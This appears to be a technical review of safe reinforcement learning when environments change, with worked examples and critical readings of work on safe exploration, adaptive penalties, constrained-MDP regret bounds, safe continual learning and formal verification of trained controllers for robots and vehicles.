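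On the Moon, the rover failed to recognise about three-quarters of the safe places. It never classified an unsafe place as safe, so the reported accuracy of 0.51 implies that roughly 64 per cent of the map was safe and that the rover recognised about 15 per cent of the map as safe. This is less cautious than it sounds, because the rover could visit at most 2 per cent of the cells in 200 steps. The version that ignored time had slightly lower recall and also took 17 unsafe actions.

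The lunar result comes from a single map, made in a way that suits the algorithm. A real shadow with a sharp edge can cross a cell in one step, but interpolation between five images turns each crossing into a fade over about 50 steps.

### What the guarantee requires

Theorem 2 of the paper states that the rover enters only safe places with probability at least 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. The theorem assumes that the designer knows L_s, L_t and a bound on the function's norm. If the true rate of change is 0.1 per step and the designer sets L_t to 0.05, a margin of 0.5 seems to last ten steps but lasts only five, so the rover may stay in a dark place for the last five of those steps.

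The random grids did not satisfy these assumptions. The safety functions came from a kernel with a variance of 1 and a length scale of 2, so their slope in any direction has a standard deviation of 0.5 per unit of distance. The algorithm assumed a slope of at most 0.1. If both figures use the same unit of distance, only about 16 per cent of slopes are that gentle. The rate of change was proportional to a cell's initial value, so it could also exceed the assumed limit of 0.1 per step in the roughly one-third of cells where that value was above 1 or below −1. The agent never failed, which is encouraging for the method in practice, but the theorem does not explain this result, and the experiment did not test its guarantee.

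The confidence intervals in the tests were also much narrower than the theorem requires. The theorem uses SafeMDP's formula for β, which gives intervals hundreds of standard deviations wide, but Wachi and colleagues set β to 2 throughout, as in SafeMDP's rover test. The formula is even harder to use when safety changes, because there is always something new to learn about a changing function. The paper's bound on γ grows with the rank of the time kernel, and for the kernels in the tests this rank increases with every step.

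*Sharper Regret Bounds for Time-Varying Gaussian Process Bandits with Constant Exploration* (2026) partly justifies a constant β. When old data lose their weight, an algorithm cannot stay overconfident about any one point for ever, so its intervals do not have to keep growing. But this result concerns how much reward an algorithm loses while it looks for the best option, and the proof is designed not to require that all intervals be right at the same time. An occasional wrong interval slightly reduces such an algorithm's reward, but it could end the rover's mission.

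The movement model must also be exact, because if the wheels spin in place even once, the rover may be left in a cell where the evidence of safety is out of date. The paper excludes yes-or-no hazards and hazards that appear between one step and the next, which are exactly the hazards for which no useful L_t exists.

Even if all this holds, the theorem covers only steps at which the rover has a certified place to go. The check in step 2 covers only the next move, which may not be far enough ahead. If the light in cells 2 to 5 of the five-cell track fades gradually instead of going out at once, the change is smooth enough for the theorem. A rover in cell 5 still finds a certified cell for its next move at every step until the last, but by then the permanently lit cell 1 is too far away. A planner with the full timetable would have moved the rover out of cell 5 much earlier. Wachi and colleagues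 claim only to reduce the possibility of getting stuck.

### Slow drift

Most of the later work concerns safe Bayesian optimisation, which is used to tune machine settings. An algorithm that can jump between settings cannot be trapped by distance, but its old measurements still go out of date. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* describes how to handle stale data as the core question for optimisation in changing conditions. Much of the research on changing conditions does not consider safety.

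Standard safe optimisation algorithms calculate their bounds in a way that assumes safety does not change. Like SafeMDP, they keep the tightest bounds found so far, so their confidence intervals can only get narrower. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) explains that they do this because SafeOpt requires a safe set that never shrinks.

Li, Zagorowska and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel*, widen the old interval before intersecting it with the new one. Suppose a setting's safety value lay between 0.5 and 0.9 at the last step and can change by at most 0.1. It must now lie between 0.4 and 1.0. If the Gaussian process currently gives 0.3 to 0.8, the two intervals overlap from 0.4 to 0.8. The standard rule, which does not widen the old interval, would give 0.5 to 0.8 and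 wrongly exclude a drop to 0.45. If the limits on change are correct and the intervals are wide enough, every setting in the safe set of their algorithm, TVSafeOpt, is provably safe with high probability.

In a simple example, the safe settings form a circle that moves away and back every 50 steps. Both algorithms start from a setting that is safe at first, unsafe at step 30 and safe again at step 100. SafeOpt counts this setting as safe throughout, while TVSafeOpt drops it from the safe set when the circle moves away.

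A more realistic test simulated three gas compressors that share a varying load. TVSafeOpt's safe sets contained 73.9 per cent fewer unsafe settings than SafeOpt's, but they still contained some. They also covered 40 per cent less of the truly safe region, and TVSafeOpt's total shortfall from the best possible performance was 74.9 per cent higher. Li and colleagues also concede that the limits on change are difficult to estimate. Their appendix on the experiments gives a version that omits these limits and relies only on the Gaussian process, but the theorem does not cover this version.

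TVSafeOpt stops when it can no longer certify any setting as safe. This is sensible if an engineer can then take over or switch the machine off, but a rover that stops because it has nowhere safe to go remains in an unsafe place.

Another way to deal with drift is to keep collecting fresh data from a policy known to be safe. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026), which concerns the timing of medical treatment, gives older patient data less weight when it calibrates its safety limits. It also alternates between the new policy and the standard of care so that the data does not all age together. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Control under Time-Varying Dynamics* (2026), which learns models of how a machine moves, discards old data instead, either by clearing it all at regular intervals or by keeping only the latest episodes.

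### Sudden change

A limit on the rate of change does not help if a part breaks. In *Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters*, Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe (2023) run SafeOpt as if nothing could change, but after every flight their program compares the measured performance with the prediction. If the difference is too large, the program throws away the old data, returns to a backup controller and starts exploring again from there.

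Their safety proof assumes that the backup controller is safe under all conditions, that changes are rare enough to leave time for learning, and that the program detects every change that matters. Most importantly, it assumes that the quadcopter survives the flight on which the change happens. These assumptions are strong, and the proof is short because little remains to be shown once they are granted. They are reasonable when a drone becomes somewhat unsteady, but not when the ground gives way.

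In one simulated test, the researchers reduced the strength of the quadcopter's attitude control to 65 per cent partway through. A version of SafeOpt that was still exploring crashed in all 50 runs because it tried new settings based on evidence gathered before the change. The new method never crashed, but neither did a version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring before the change. On a real quadcopter, with control strength cut to 40 per cent, each version of SafeOpt crashed in 2 of 10 runs and the new method in none. Ten runs are too few to show that these rates differ.

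### Changes the agent can see or predict

The problem becomes easier if the agent can observe the hazard itself. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes a cart that balances a pole and follows a moving target while two obstacles close in from the sides. As the obstacles move, the method adjusts the region from which the cart can still recover. The agent learned the task without violating a constraint.

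Other researchers try to forecast the change. In *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) trains driving agents in a simulator where traffic density, the aggressiveness of other drivers and sensor noise may change between episodes. The program estimates these conditions at the start of an episode, forecasts how they will develop and cautiously predicts the distance to other cars. A filter then simulates possible manoeuvres and rejects those that leave too little distance. If none are left, it falls back on an action such as braking.

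In a merging task where conditions changed after 30 per cent of episodes, agents without a constraint collided in 17.5 per cent of cases. A fixed constraint reduced this to 6.7 per cent, adapting the constraint to current conditions reduced it to 2.7 per cent, and forecasting reduced it to 2.0 per cent. The full method, which also allows for errors in the forecast, reached 0.2 per cent. The fixed constraint therefore accounted for most of the reduction. Most of the rest came from measuring current conditions and allowing for error, and little came from the forecast itself. The full method also cut collisions from about 5.5 to 0.2 per cent when conditions never changed, which means much of its added benefit comes from general caution.

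The filter's formula may contribute to this. It checks the car's position several steps ahead against the conditions forecast for the same number of episodes ahead, although conditions stay constant within an episode. Because they stay constant, the test does not include the rover's problem, in which a place becomes unsafe while the agent is standing in it.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) compares the speed of the predicted change with the speed at which the agent has adapted in the past. If the change is faster, the program tightens the constraints before it arrives. A rover could use the same comparison to decide whether it can still outrun a shadow. As with ST-SafeMDP, the safety argument holds only while change stays within bounds and the agent still has a safe action.

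## Adapting penalties and limits when the environment changes

A penalty can become outdated even if the same states remain unsafe, because the way the agent moves, the rewards it earns or the limit it must meet may change.

### A fixed penalty under new conditions

Suppose a controller runs a pump whose bearing, once it passes a certain temperature, breaks within 10 steps whatever the controller does. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, γ is 0.99, and the designer subtracts 1 for every step after the breakdown. By the bound of Thomas and colleagues, any penalty above 1/γ¹⁰ − 1 ≈ 0.11 per step is enough, so 1 is ample.

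Engineers now fit a better cooling system. An overheated bearing still breaks, but it may take 100 steps to do so. Discounting shrinks the penalty for a later breakdown more, so the bound rises to 1.73. The current penalty of 1 no longer meets it, and is enough only for delays of up to 68 steps.

The bound is a sufficient condition, so if it is not met, the optimal policy is no longer guaranteed to be safe but may still be, depending on the rewards. Running the pump as hard as possible earns at most 1 per step for 100 steps and then loses 1 per step for ever, for a return of 63.4 − 36.6 = 26.8. Running it gently at a reward of r per step returns 100r. The optimal policy therefore still protects the bearing if gentle running earns 0.3 per step, but destroys it if gentle running earns only 0.2. With the old cooling, running the pump hard returned about −81, so it was never worthwhile.

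A change in the rewards has a similar effect. If the pumped water becomes twice as valuable, so that rewards lie between 0 and 2, the required penalty doubles. For a breakdown after 60 steps, it rises from 0.83 to 1.66, so a penalty of 1 is no longer enough.

Changing the accepted risk does not affect the penalised problem, because the problem does not include the risk limit. The warehouse robot gives up its shortcut at a penalty of 1,000 whether the owner accepts a risk of 0.5 or 0.2 per cent.

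A designer who can foresee the range of conditions can choose a penalty for the worst of them. A penalty of 2 per step would have covered the pump with either cooling system. But the agent still follows a policy trained under the old conditions. On a dry road, the car from the braking example can slow down by 1 every second, so it needs 6 cells to stop from a speed of 4. If it can slow down only every other second on ice, its speeds are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and it needs 12 cells. A policy trained on dry roads may wait until the pedestrian is 7 cells away before braking. On ice, the car then hits the pedestrian in the third second, and a larger collision penalty cannot prevent this unless the agent retrains first.

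### Following a gradual change

A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty automatically, but only after the cost has exceeded the limit. Suppose the shortcut robot has settled at its risk limit of 0.5 per cent, taking the shortcut on half of its trips, with a multiplier of 10. Then fast delivery becomes twice as valuable, so the shortcut adds 20 to the return instead of 10. The multiplier has to rise above 20 before the robot uses the shortcut less. With the same step sizes, the robot takes the shortcut on every trip for six rounds, at twice the accepted risk.

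Now suppose the gain from the shortcut grows by only 1 per round. The multiplier has to grow by 1 per round too, and it grows only while the cost is above the limit. With a step size of 4, the cost has to stay 0.25 percentage points above the limit. Stooke and colleagues add a term for the current excess to stop the swings, but even with this term the robot settles at a risk of 0.75 per cent and stays there as long as the gain keeps growing. If the gain grew a tenth as fast, the excess would be a tenth as large.

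Researchers have proved more general bounds on how much an agent loses while it adapts to a change. Ding and Lavaei (2022), in *Provably Efficient Primal-Dual Method for CMDPs with Non-stationary Objectives and Constraints*, let the rewards, costs and transition probabilities differ from one episode to the next. The agent must detect these changes from the rewards, costs and states it encounters. Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Efficient Model-Free Algorithms for Non-stationary CMDPs*, study the same setting with a simpler algorithm that doesn't learn a model of the environment. Both papers set a minimum for a "utility" rather than a maximum for cost. The two forms are equivalent, and the formulas here use cost.

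The *variation budget* B measures how much the environment changes in total:

B = sum of (largest change in reward + largest change in cost + largest change in transition probabilities).

The sum runs over every step of the episode and every pair of successive episodes, and each "largest change" is the largest over all states and actions. If the cost of an action at one step rises by 0.001 after each of 1,000 episodes, this uses 1 unit of the budget. A single jump from 0 to 1 uses the same amount, so the budget does not distinguish slow drift from sudden change.

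Two totals over K episodes measure how well the agent does:

R(K) = expected sum of (best return possible within the limit − agent's return)

V(K) = expected sum of (agent's cost − limit)

R(K) is the *dynamic regret*, which compares the agent in each episode with the best policy for that episode. The best policy may change between episodes. V(K) is the *total constraint violation*.

The algorithm of Wei and colleagues divides the K episodes into frames of K^0.6/B^(2/3) episodes each, where B is the budget for change in the environment. Within a frame, it learns one table of values for the reward and another for the constraint, much as Q-learning does. It makes both tables optimistic, partly to allow for changes within the frame. At the end of the frame, it deletes the tables and starts again, but it keeps and updates a weight that works like a Lagrange multiplier. For 100,000 episodes, a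 frame lasts 1,000 episodes with a budget of 1 and 250 with a budget of 8, because old data become misleading sooner when the environment changes more.

Their Theorem 1 covers a problem with S states, A actions and H steps per episode. It assumes that the designer knows B and that in every episode some policy satisfies the limit with a margin of at least δ to spare. If K is large enough, then

R(K) = Õ(H⁴ S^(1/2) A^(1/2) B^(1/3) K^(4/5)) and V(K) = 0,

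where Õ leaves out constants and logarithms. In words, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows, and over the whole run the agent's costs do not exceed the limit on average. The loss shrinks slowly. Halving the bound on the average loss takes 32 times as many episodes, since K^(4/5)/K = K^(−1/5). Wei and colleagues also give a version for an unknown budget, which adds a second learning process to choose the settings. Its regret grows as K^(8/9), so halving the average takes 512 times as many episodes.

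Even for a problem with 5 states, 2 actions, 10 steps per episode and a margin of 1, the theorem's formula requires K to be more than 10⁵⁵ episodes. The bound is also useful only if the environment changes less and less often. If it keeps changing at a steady rate, B grows in proportion to K, so B^(1/3)K^(4/5) grows faster than K and the bound no longer rules out any loss. The theorem shows that an agent can in principle satisfy a limit on average without knowing how its environment changes, but an engineer can learn little from it about a particular machine.

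Even when the total violation is zero, individual episodes can be very dangerous, because safe episodes offset unsafe ones. Suppose the limit is a 0.5 per cent risk of failure per trip. A robot makes 990 trips without any risk and then 10 trips with a 50 per cent risk each. Its total risk is 10 × 0.5 = 5, which equals the 1,000 × 0.005 that the limit allows, so the total violation is zero. But the robot is almost certain to fail at least once in the last ten trips. If the environment changed after trip 990, the robot would still have been adapting during those ten trips.

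Ding and Lavaei justify using the total by citing supply chains and energy systems, where supply has to match demand only in the long run. This is reasonable for goods in a warehouse, because a surplus on Monday can cover a shortage on Tuesday, but a trip without a collision does not make up for a collision on the next trip. They also argue that an agent that does not know the changing costs in advance may be unable to meet the limit in every episode.

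Ding and Lavaei's bounds let the total violation grow, but more slowly than the number of episodes. Under one set of assumptions, the designer can trade safety against return. Over M episodes, regret and violation can both grow as M^(3/4), or regret can grow as M^(2/3) and violation as M^(5/6). They also allow the limit to change from one episode to the next, which the 2023 paper does not, but the agent has to know each new limit.

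### Conditions that come back

Deleting old data is wasteful if the old conditions return. A robot that has learned to walk on sand and then on rock should not have to relearn how to walk on sand or what is dangerous there. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether current methods can adapt, retain what they have learned and stay safe at the same time.

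In two of their three tests, a simulated robot (a two-legged "cheetah" in one, a four-legged "ant" in the other) earns reward for running fast but incurs a cost of 1 for every step on which it exceeds a speed limit. The researchers remove or restore legs after every million steps, over eight stages that repeat each condition at least once. In the third test, a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats all three, with two million steps for each task. A mug of coffee stands in the way, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees, which is 90 when the mug lies flat. The speed limits and the mug rule never change, and the learning algorithm receives a signal whenever the task changes.

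Some of the methods use *elastic weight consolidation* (EWC) to reduce forgetting. After each task, the program records the network's parameters θ* and estimates how important each of them was for choosing actions. During later tasks, training also has to keep down a multiple of

Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where Fᵢ is the importance of parameter i. The network can then change its unimportant parameters freely, while changes to important ones are expensive. Safe EWC, one of two methods that Coursey and colleagues propose, combines this with the classical method by subtracting 5 times the cost from the reward. The other, Cost-Fisher EWC, leaves the reward alone but gives less importance to parameters when they led to costly behaviour, so that the network can unlearn it.

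The table shows averages over all tasks and five training runs. Forgetting is the performance an agent lost between leaving a task and returning to it, as a share of what it had gained by learning the task.

| Method | Cheetah: return | Forgetting | Cost | Arm: tasks completed | Forgetting | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ignoring costs | 2,079 | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,000 |
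| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,000 |
| Cost-Fisher EWC | 2,067 | 0.22 | 6,294 | 79% | 0.51 | 126,000 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 69,000 |
| PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | 1,554 | 0.28 | 831 | 12% | 0.03 | 56,000 |
| The same with the terms of Stooke and colleagues | 1,488 | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,000 |
| Safe EWC, fixed penalty | 1,631 | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,000 |

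With the arm, safety clearly conflicted with doing the task. Every method with a cost below 60,000 completed fewer than one in six tasks. These agents also forgot little, mainly because they had learned little. With the cheetah, the fixed penalty had the lowest cost and the highest return of the four methods that try to limit cost. With the ant, the fixed penalty reduced the cost from 9,181 to 312 and the return from 3,282 to 2,690.

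Coursey and colleagues also see a fundamental tension between safety and remembering, but the evidence is weaker. On the cheetah, only CPO forgot much more than ordinary PPO. The two Lagrangian methods forgot about as much as PPO, although they reduced the cost by about 90 per cent. Results on the ant were similar, and CPO again forgot the most. The extra forgetting looks more like a weakness of CPO than a general conflict between safety and remembering.

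It is also unclear how much EWC contributed to Safe EWC's results, because no agent used the penalty without EWC. On the cheetah, adding EWC to PPO left forgetting unchanged at 0.24, and it fell only when the researchers also added the penalty. The penalty may therefore explain most of the improvement. The differences between methods are also uncertain because costs varied widely. The cheetah's cost under Safe EWC had a standard deviation of 452, larger than its mean, and PPO's cost in the arm test had a standard deviation of about 246,000.

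Another test shows that it matters where a program applies a penalty. Instead of subtracting 5 times the cost from the reward, Coursey and colleagues added it directly to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The cost rose from 393 to 6,423. They suggest that the cost term was too weak compared with the others. But all the reported results are identical, down to the last decimal, to those of PPO with EWC and no penalty, so the added term more likely had no effect at all. The measured cost is a fixed number once the data are collected, so adding it to the loss does not affect how the algorithm changes the network. Subtracting it from the reward does, because the algorithm then makes the actions that led to the cost less likely.

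The agents also became less safe when the environment changed. When the arm switched from the tap to the button, CPO began to knock over the mug more often, although it had already learned to avoid this. This happened again when it encountered the button a second time. Safe EWC avoided these spikes but rarely completed the task. The results for the running robots probably understate the problem, because their cost measures only speed. A robot that has just lost a leg and stumbles slowly incurs no cost, even if it would be likely to damage itself in reality.

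### Changes that can be forecast

If the agent can forecast a change, it can become more cautious before the change happens. Four papers from 2026 propose ways to do this, or at least to adjust the safety rules while the agent is acting. Timofey Tomashevskiy of McMaster University wrote all four and used the same driving simulator in each, so they do not independently confirm one another. Three rely mainly on a task in which a car merges onto a motorway, and the fourth includes this task among others.

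| Method | What it has to estimate or predict | Measure | No safety mechanism | Fixed constraint | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive constraints | future traffic, speed of adaptation | violations per run | 165.1 | 4.76 | 1.55 |
| Runtime control | risk of the next action | collision rate | 8.2% | not tested | 0.7% |
| Adjustment speed | size of the coming change, risk of the next action | share of unsafe steps after a change | 6.9% | not tested | 4.4% |
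| Constraints from forecasts | future conditions and distances | collision rate | 17.5% | 6.7% | 0.2% |

The method with adaptive constraints compares how fast the environment changes with how fast the agent adapts. It also sets minimum distances and times to collision according to current and predicted traffic, and divides a safety budget among the remaining steps. In Tomashevskiy's results, a fixed constraint already removed 97 per cent of the violations but reduced the reward by a third. The adaptive constraints then removed two-thirds of the remaining violations and reduced the reward by another 8 per cent. However, the program read the traffic conditions directly from the simulator. A real car would have to infer them from its sensors and would sometimes be wrong.

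Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, develops the safety budget further. If R is the unused part of the budget and n the number of steps left, the program blocks any action whose estimated cost is above

(R/n) × g,

where g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or has just changed. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps and g = 1, the car may incur a cost of 0.1 on the first step. If it has used up 8 after 50 steps, the threshold drops to 2/50 = 0.04. The program does not retrain the policy, so it can act at once when conditions change, before the agent has learned anything new.

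This turns a limit on total cost into a rule for each step, but the rule is looser when the agent has incurred less cost so far. A car that incurs no cost in the first 99 steps is allowed to incur a cost of 10, the whole budget, on the last one, unless the traffic lowers g. The paper's first theorem is that every action stays below the threshold, assuming that such an action always exists. A car that is already too close to stop may have no such action. Checking the cost of the next action also cannot guarantee that the car stays inside the viability kernel.

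The average collision rate over four driving tasks fell from 8.2 to 0.7 per cent. But Tomashevskiy compared the method only with an agent that had no shield. A shield with a fixed threshold might have achieved most of this reduction, just as the fixed constraint achieved most of the improvement in the paper on adaptive constraints.

The third method asks whether the agent can learn fast enough. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, has a network summarise the current driving conditions as a list of numbers and forecast that list ten updates ahead. The distance between the two lists is the size of the coming change, A. The program compares it with a capacity C, which it estimates from earlier changes after which the agent became safe again. If A/C is above 1, the program blocks more actions and also subtracts a penalty from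 the reward:

β × (A/C − 1) × estimated cost of the action.

For β = 10, a capacity of 2, a predicted change of 3 and an estimated cost of 0.4, the penalty is 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2. If the predicted change is 2 or less, there is no penalty, even for a dangerous action. Because the penalty applies to danger only during rapid change, it supplements ordinary safety rules.

The estimate of C uses only the changes from which the agent recovered, and ignores changes of the same size from which it did not. If all earlier changes had size 3 and the agent recovered from only half of them, the estimated capacity is still 3.

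The experiment also provides little evidence about how well agents recover after a change. The conditions changed with a probability of one-half at every step, or about every two steps. Tomashevskiy measured violations in the 1,000 steps after each change, but each such period contains about 500 further changes. Without a safety mechanism, 6.9 per cent of steps were unsafe in this early period and 7.0 per cent between 3,000 and 5,000 steps after a change, so there was no visible early rise in violations for the method to reduce. The penalty alone lowered the early figure to 5.6 per cent, but the margin of error was 2.2 percentage points. Blocking actions alone lowered it to 5.1 per cent, and using both lowered it to 4.4 per cent. In the later period, blocking alone did better than the combination, with 3.1 per cent of steps unsafe against 4.0 per cent. Tomashevskiy does not report how much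 return the agents lost.

The fourth method, which sets constraints from forecasts, was also tested further at different rates of change. Without a safety mechanism, the collision rate of DQN agents rose from 5.6 per cent when conditions never changed to 19.1 per cent when they changed after half of all episodes. With the full method, it stayed below 1 per cent throughout. Tomashevskiy then tried the method on three road layouts not used for the main test, and collisions fell by more than 90 per cent on each. The result for merging is doubtful. The summary gives collision rates of 14.76 and 1.88 per cent, but the detailed results average 11.76 and 0.34, which are exactly the summary's figures for the motorway layout. The two rows were probably swapped, or one of them was copied by mistake. These experiments used three training runs for each setting.

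### Abrupt changes

When a road freezes or a robot's leg breaks without warning, the agent has to act at least once under conditions it has not yet recognised. Restarting on a schedule is a slow response. If a frame lasts 1,000 episodes and the change comes just after a restart, the agent may mix old and new data for almost the whole frame. Remembering earlier conditions helps only if they return. If the change is permanent and the conditions are new to the agent, EWC can hinder adaptation, because it keeps important parameters near values that suited the old conditions and adds another such restriction after every task.

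Detecting the change is a separate problem. Coursey and colleagues signalled every change to their algorithms, reasoning that losing a leg is easy to notice. They point out that subtler changes need less adaptation but are harder to detect. Forecasts can miss changes too, and Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the rules in the adaptive constraints may be wrong if conditions change abruptly in a way that is new to the predictor.

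Protection against such changes has to be in place beforehand. A shield that uses braking distances for a dry road lets the car travel at speed 4 with 7 cells in front of it, so it does not prevent the collision on ice. A shield that uses the distances for ice keeps more than 12 cells clear at that speed and is safe on both surfaces. But the car then has to drive more slowly on dry roads too, unless it can tell that they are dry.

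## Testing whether the trained agent is safe

Failure counts from training are poor evidence about the finished agent, because the policy was still changing when those failures happened. To test an agent, the designer freezes the policy, then decides exactly what the test should establish. The test might aim to show that the agent never fails when started from any state in a given set, that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 episodes, or that its average cost stays below 25 per episode.

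One failure disproves the claim that the agent never fails, but no number of successful runs can prove it, because the next starting state may lead to a crash. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, note that industry widely uses test runs because they work for large systems, but that they give no formal guarantee. Supporting a claim about failure probability requires counting failures in independent episodes, while a claim about average cost requires enough episodes to include the rare ones with very high costs.

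### Counting failures

If an agent fails with probability p in each episode, it gets through n independent episodes without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. This probability falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If the designer runs 3,000 test episodes and sees no failures, the failure probability is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This is because an agent that fails in 0.1 per cent of episodes or more would complete all 3,000 without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. A single failure raises the upper limit to about 0.16 per cent.

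This is weak evidence about rare disasters. In a fleet that makes 10,000 trips a day, a crash probability of just under 0.1 per cent means almost ten crashes a day. The designer would need about 11 million trips without a crash, which is three years of operation, to show with the same confidence that the fleet crashes less than once a year on average.

The 95 per cent figure also holds only if the designer tests one agent once. If 20 agents each crash on 0.1 per cent of trips, and each makes 3,000 test trips, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one of them has no crashes. That agent is no safer than the others; it was only lucky in the test. It is better to choose an agent on one set of episodes and then test it on a new set.

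The result applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. If the floor is wet on 1 trip in 1,000, a test of 3,000 trips includes about three wet ones. Even if none of those three ends in a crash, the crash probability on wet floors could still be as high as 63 per cent, so the designer has to test wet floors separately. Running the same route 3,000 times in a simulator where nothing varies gives no more information than running it once.

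The average number of unsafe steps per episode can mislead in a similar way. If an agent averages 25 because it takes 1,000 unsafe steps in 1 episode out of 40 and none in the rest, a test of 20 episodes has a 60 per cent chance of recording none. If the designer knows only that an episode contains between 0 and 1,000 unsafe steps, they need about 60,000 episodes to show with 95 per cent confidence, using a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality, that the true average is at most 5 above the measured one.

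### Using values as a check

The theory of Massiani and colleagues suggests a check that needs no test runs. If the penalty is large enough, every state in the viability kernel has a higher value than every state outside it. Comparing a state's value with a threshold between the two groups therefore shows whether the agent can still avoid failure from that state.

In the shelf robot example, suppose the fall lasts 1 unit of time, the time horizon is 1 and the penalty is 10. The lowest value on the shelf is −0.993, at the open edge. The highest value off the shelf is 0.632 − 3.68 = −3.05, at the start of the fall. Any threshold between these two numbers, such as −2, separates positions on the shelf from those off it. A threshold of zero does not, because every position on the shelf except the far end has a negative value.

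When time runs in steps, the two groups of values can overlap even if the penalty is large enough to make the optimal policy safe. A larger penalty separates them, but the gap can be very small. For the satellite whose reward penalised motion, only thresholds between −4.54 and −4.53 worked at a penalty of 136.

Massiani and colleagues also computed values for the satellite with the penalty as the only reward. States in the kernel then have a value of exactly 0 and all others have a negative value, so the threshold is easy to choose. But with a penalty of 1, the gap between the two groups was only 0.0054. A larger penalty multiplies all the values by the same factor, so the check still needs the same relative accuracy.

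The satellite's values were exact, but a neural network estimates values, and ordinary training does not limit its errors. With a threshold of −2, an estimate that is 1.1 too high makes a robot that has just driven off the shelf look safe. Errors are also likely to be largest in dangerous states, because a careful agent rarely visits them. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) concludes that learned safety functions carry no guarantee and need a separate check afterwards. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* makes the same objection to methods that use learned values as constraints.

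A designer can still use the estimates to test more efficiently, by starting the simulator in states whose estimated values are just above the threshold and counting how often the agent fails. These runs are necessary even if the values are exact, because a high value shows that some policy can avoid failure from a state, but the trained policy may not be that one.

### Proving that a policy is safe

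To prove that a policy never fails from any state in a given set, researchers can use *reachability analysis*, which follows whole sets of states instead of single runs:

1. Enclose all the starting states in boxes, which are ranges of values for each state variable.
2. Find the action that the policy takes in each box, and split any box in which it takes more than one.
3. Calculate boxes that contain every state the system could reach by the next step, and check every state it could pass through on the way.
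4. If any of these states may be a failure, stop without a proof.
5. If the new boxes lie entirely inside those of the previous step, the system can never reach anything new, and the policy is safe for ever. Otherwise repeat from step 2.

One possible policy for the braking car keeps the speed at 4 until the pedestrian is less than 11 cells away, then brakes fully. The car may start 11 to 14 cells from the pedestrian.

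| Second | Speed | Distance at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 7 to 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 to 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 to 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 to 4 |

The car then stops, so this one calculation proves it safe from every distance in the range, including fractions of a cell. In realistic systems the exact sets have complicated shapes, so the program has to enclose them in boxes that are slightly too large. If each box extended 0.3 cells too far at both ends, the lower limit after four seconds would be −0.2. The program would report a possible collision, although the car never comes closer than 1 cell. A failed proof therefore doesn't show that a policy is unsafe.

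In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) applied this analysis to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Their networks divide the states into a finite number of cells and take the same action throughout each cell, which makes step 2 easy. When a proof fails, their program looks for different actions in a few cells, going back several steps if necessary, and tries the proof again.

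One task was adaptive cruise control, in which a car must not run into the car in front. The state has only two variables, the cars' distance apart and relative speed. The program repaired all five trained controllers and proved them safe for unlimited time, from starting states that covered about 96 per cent of the relevant safe region. This took about 19 seconds per controller when the program was given only the definition of a collision. By contrast, when the researchers gave ordinary neural-network controllers another 200,000 steps of training with an existing method, each still had at least one collision in tests. But the proof assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so it does not cover sudden braking.

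In another task, the original controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but the analysis found a possible failure after three steps. The program changed 39 cells and then obtained a proof. Kresse and colleagues say the possible failure may have been a rare event that the test runs missed or a result of boxes that were too large. By the formula above, 1,000 runs without a failure are consistent with a failure probability of up to 0.3 per cent.

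*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls scalability the dominant bottleneck for proofs that cover many steps. Most of the tools it lists check single decisions, such as whether a small sensor error could make a robot drive forwards when an obstacle is straight ahead. Even this problem is NP-hard, and a proof that the robot always brakes for obstacles would not show that it brakes early enough.

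Safety can be proved for much larger systems if they have a special structure. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) reports a proof for a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables. The method requires a monotone system, in which larger values now never lead to smaller values later. It also requires that an unsafe state remain unsafe if any of its values increases. The program then has to check only the boundary of the safe region. Many robots do not have this structure.

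### Finding out what went wrong

High return with occasional failures suggests that the penalty is too small, but the agent may also have learned badly, or the failures may be unavoidable. To tell these apart, the designer can compare the agent's return, including penalties, with that of a more cautious version. For the delivery robot, the cautious version could have a speed limit. With a crash penalty of 1,000, the fast robot still has the higher return, so the penalty is too small and more training won't help. Raising the penalty to 10,000 gives the slow robot the higher return, so that penalty is large enough and the agent has not learned to respond to it. If the slow robot crashes just as often, speed is not the cause, and the designer has to look for another way to prevent the crashes.

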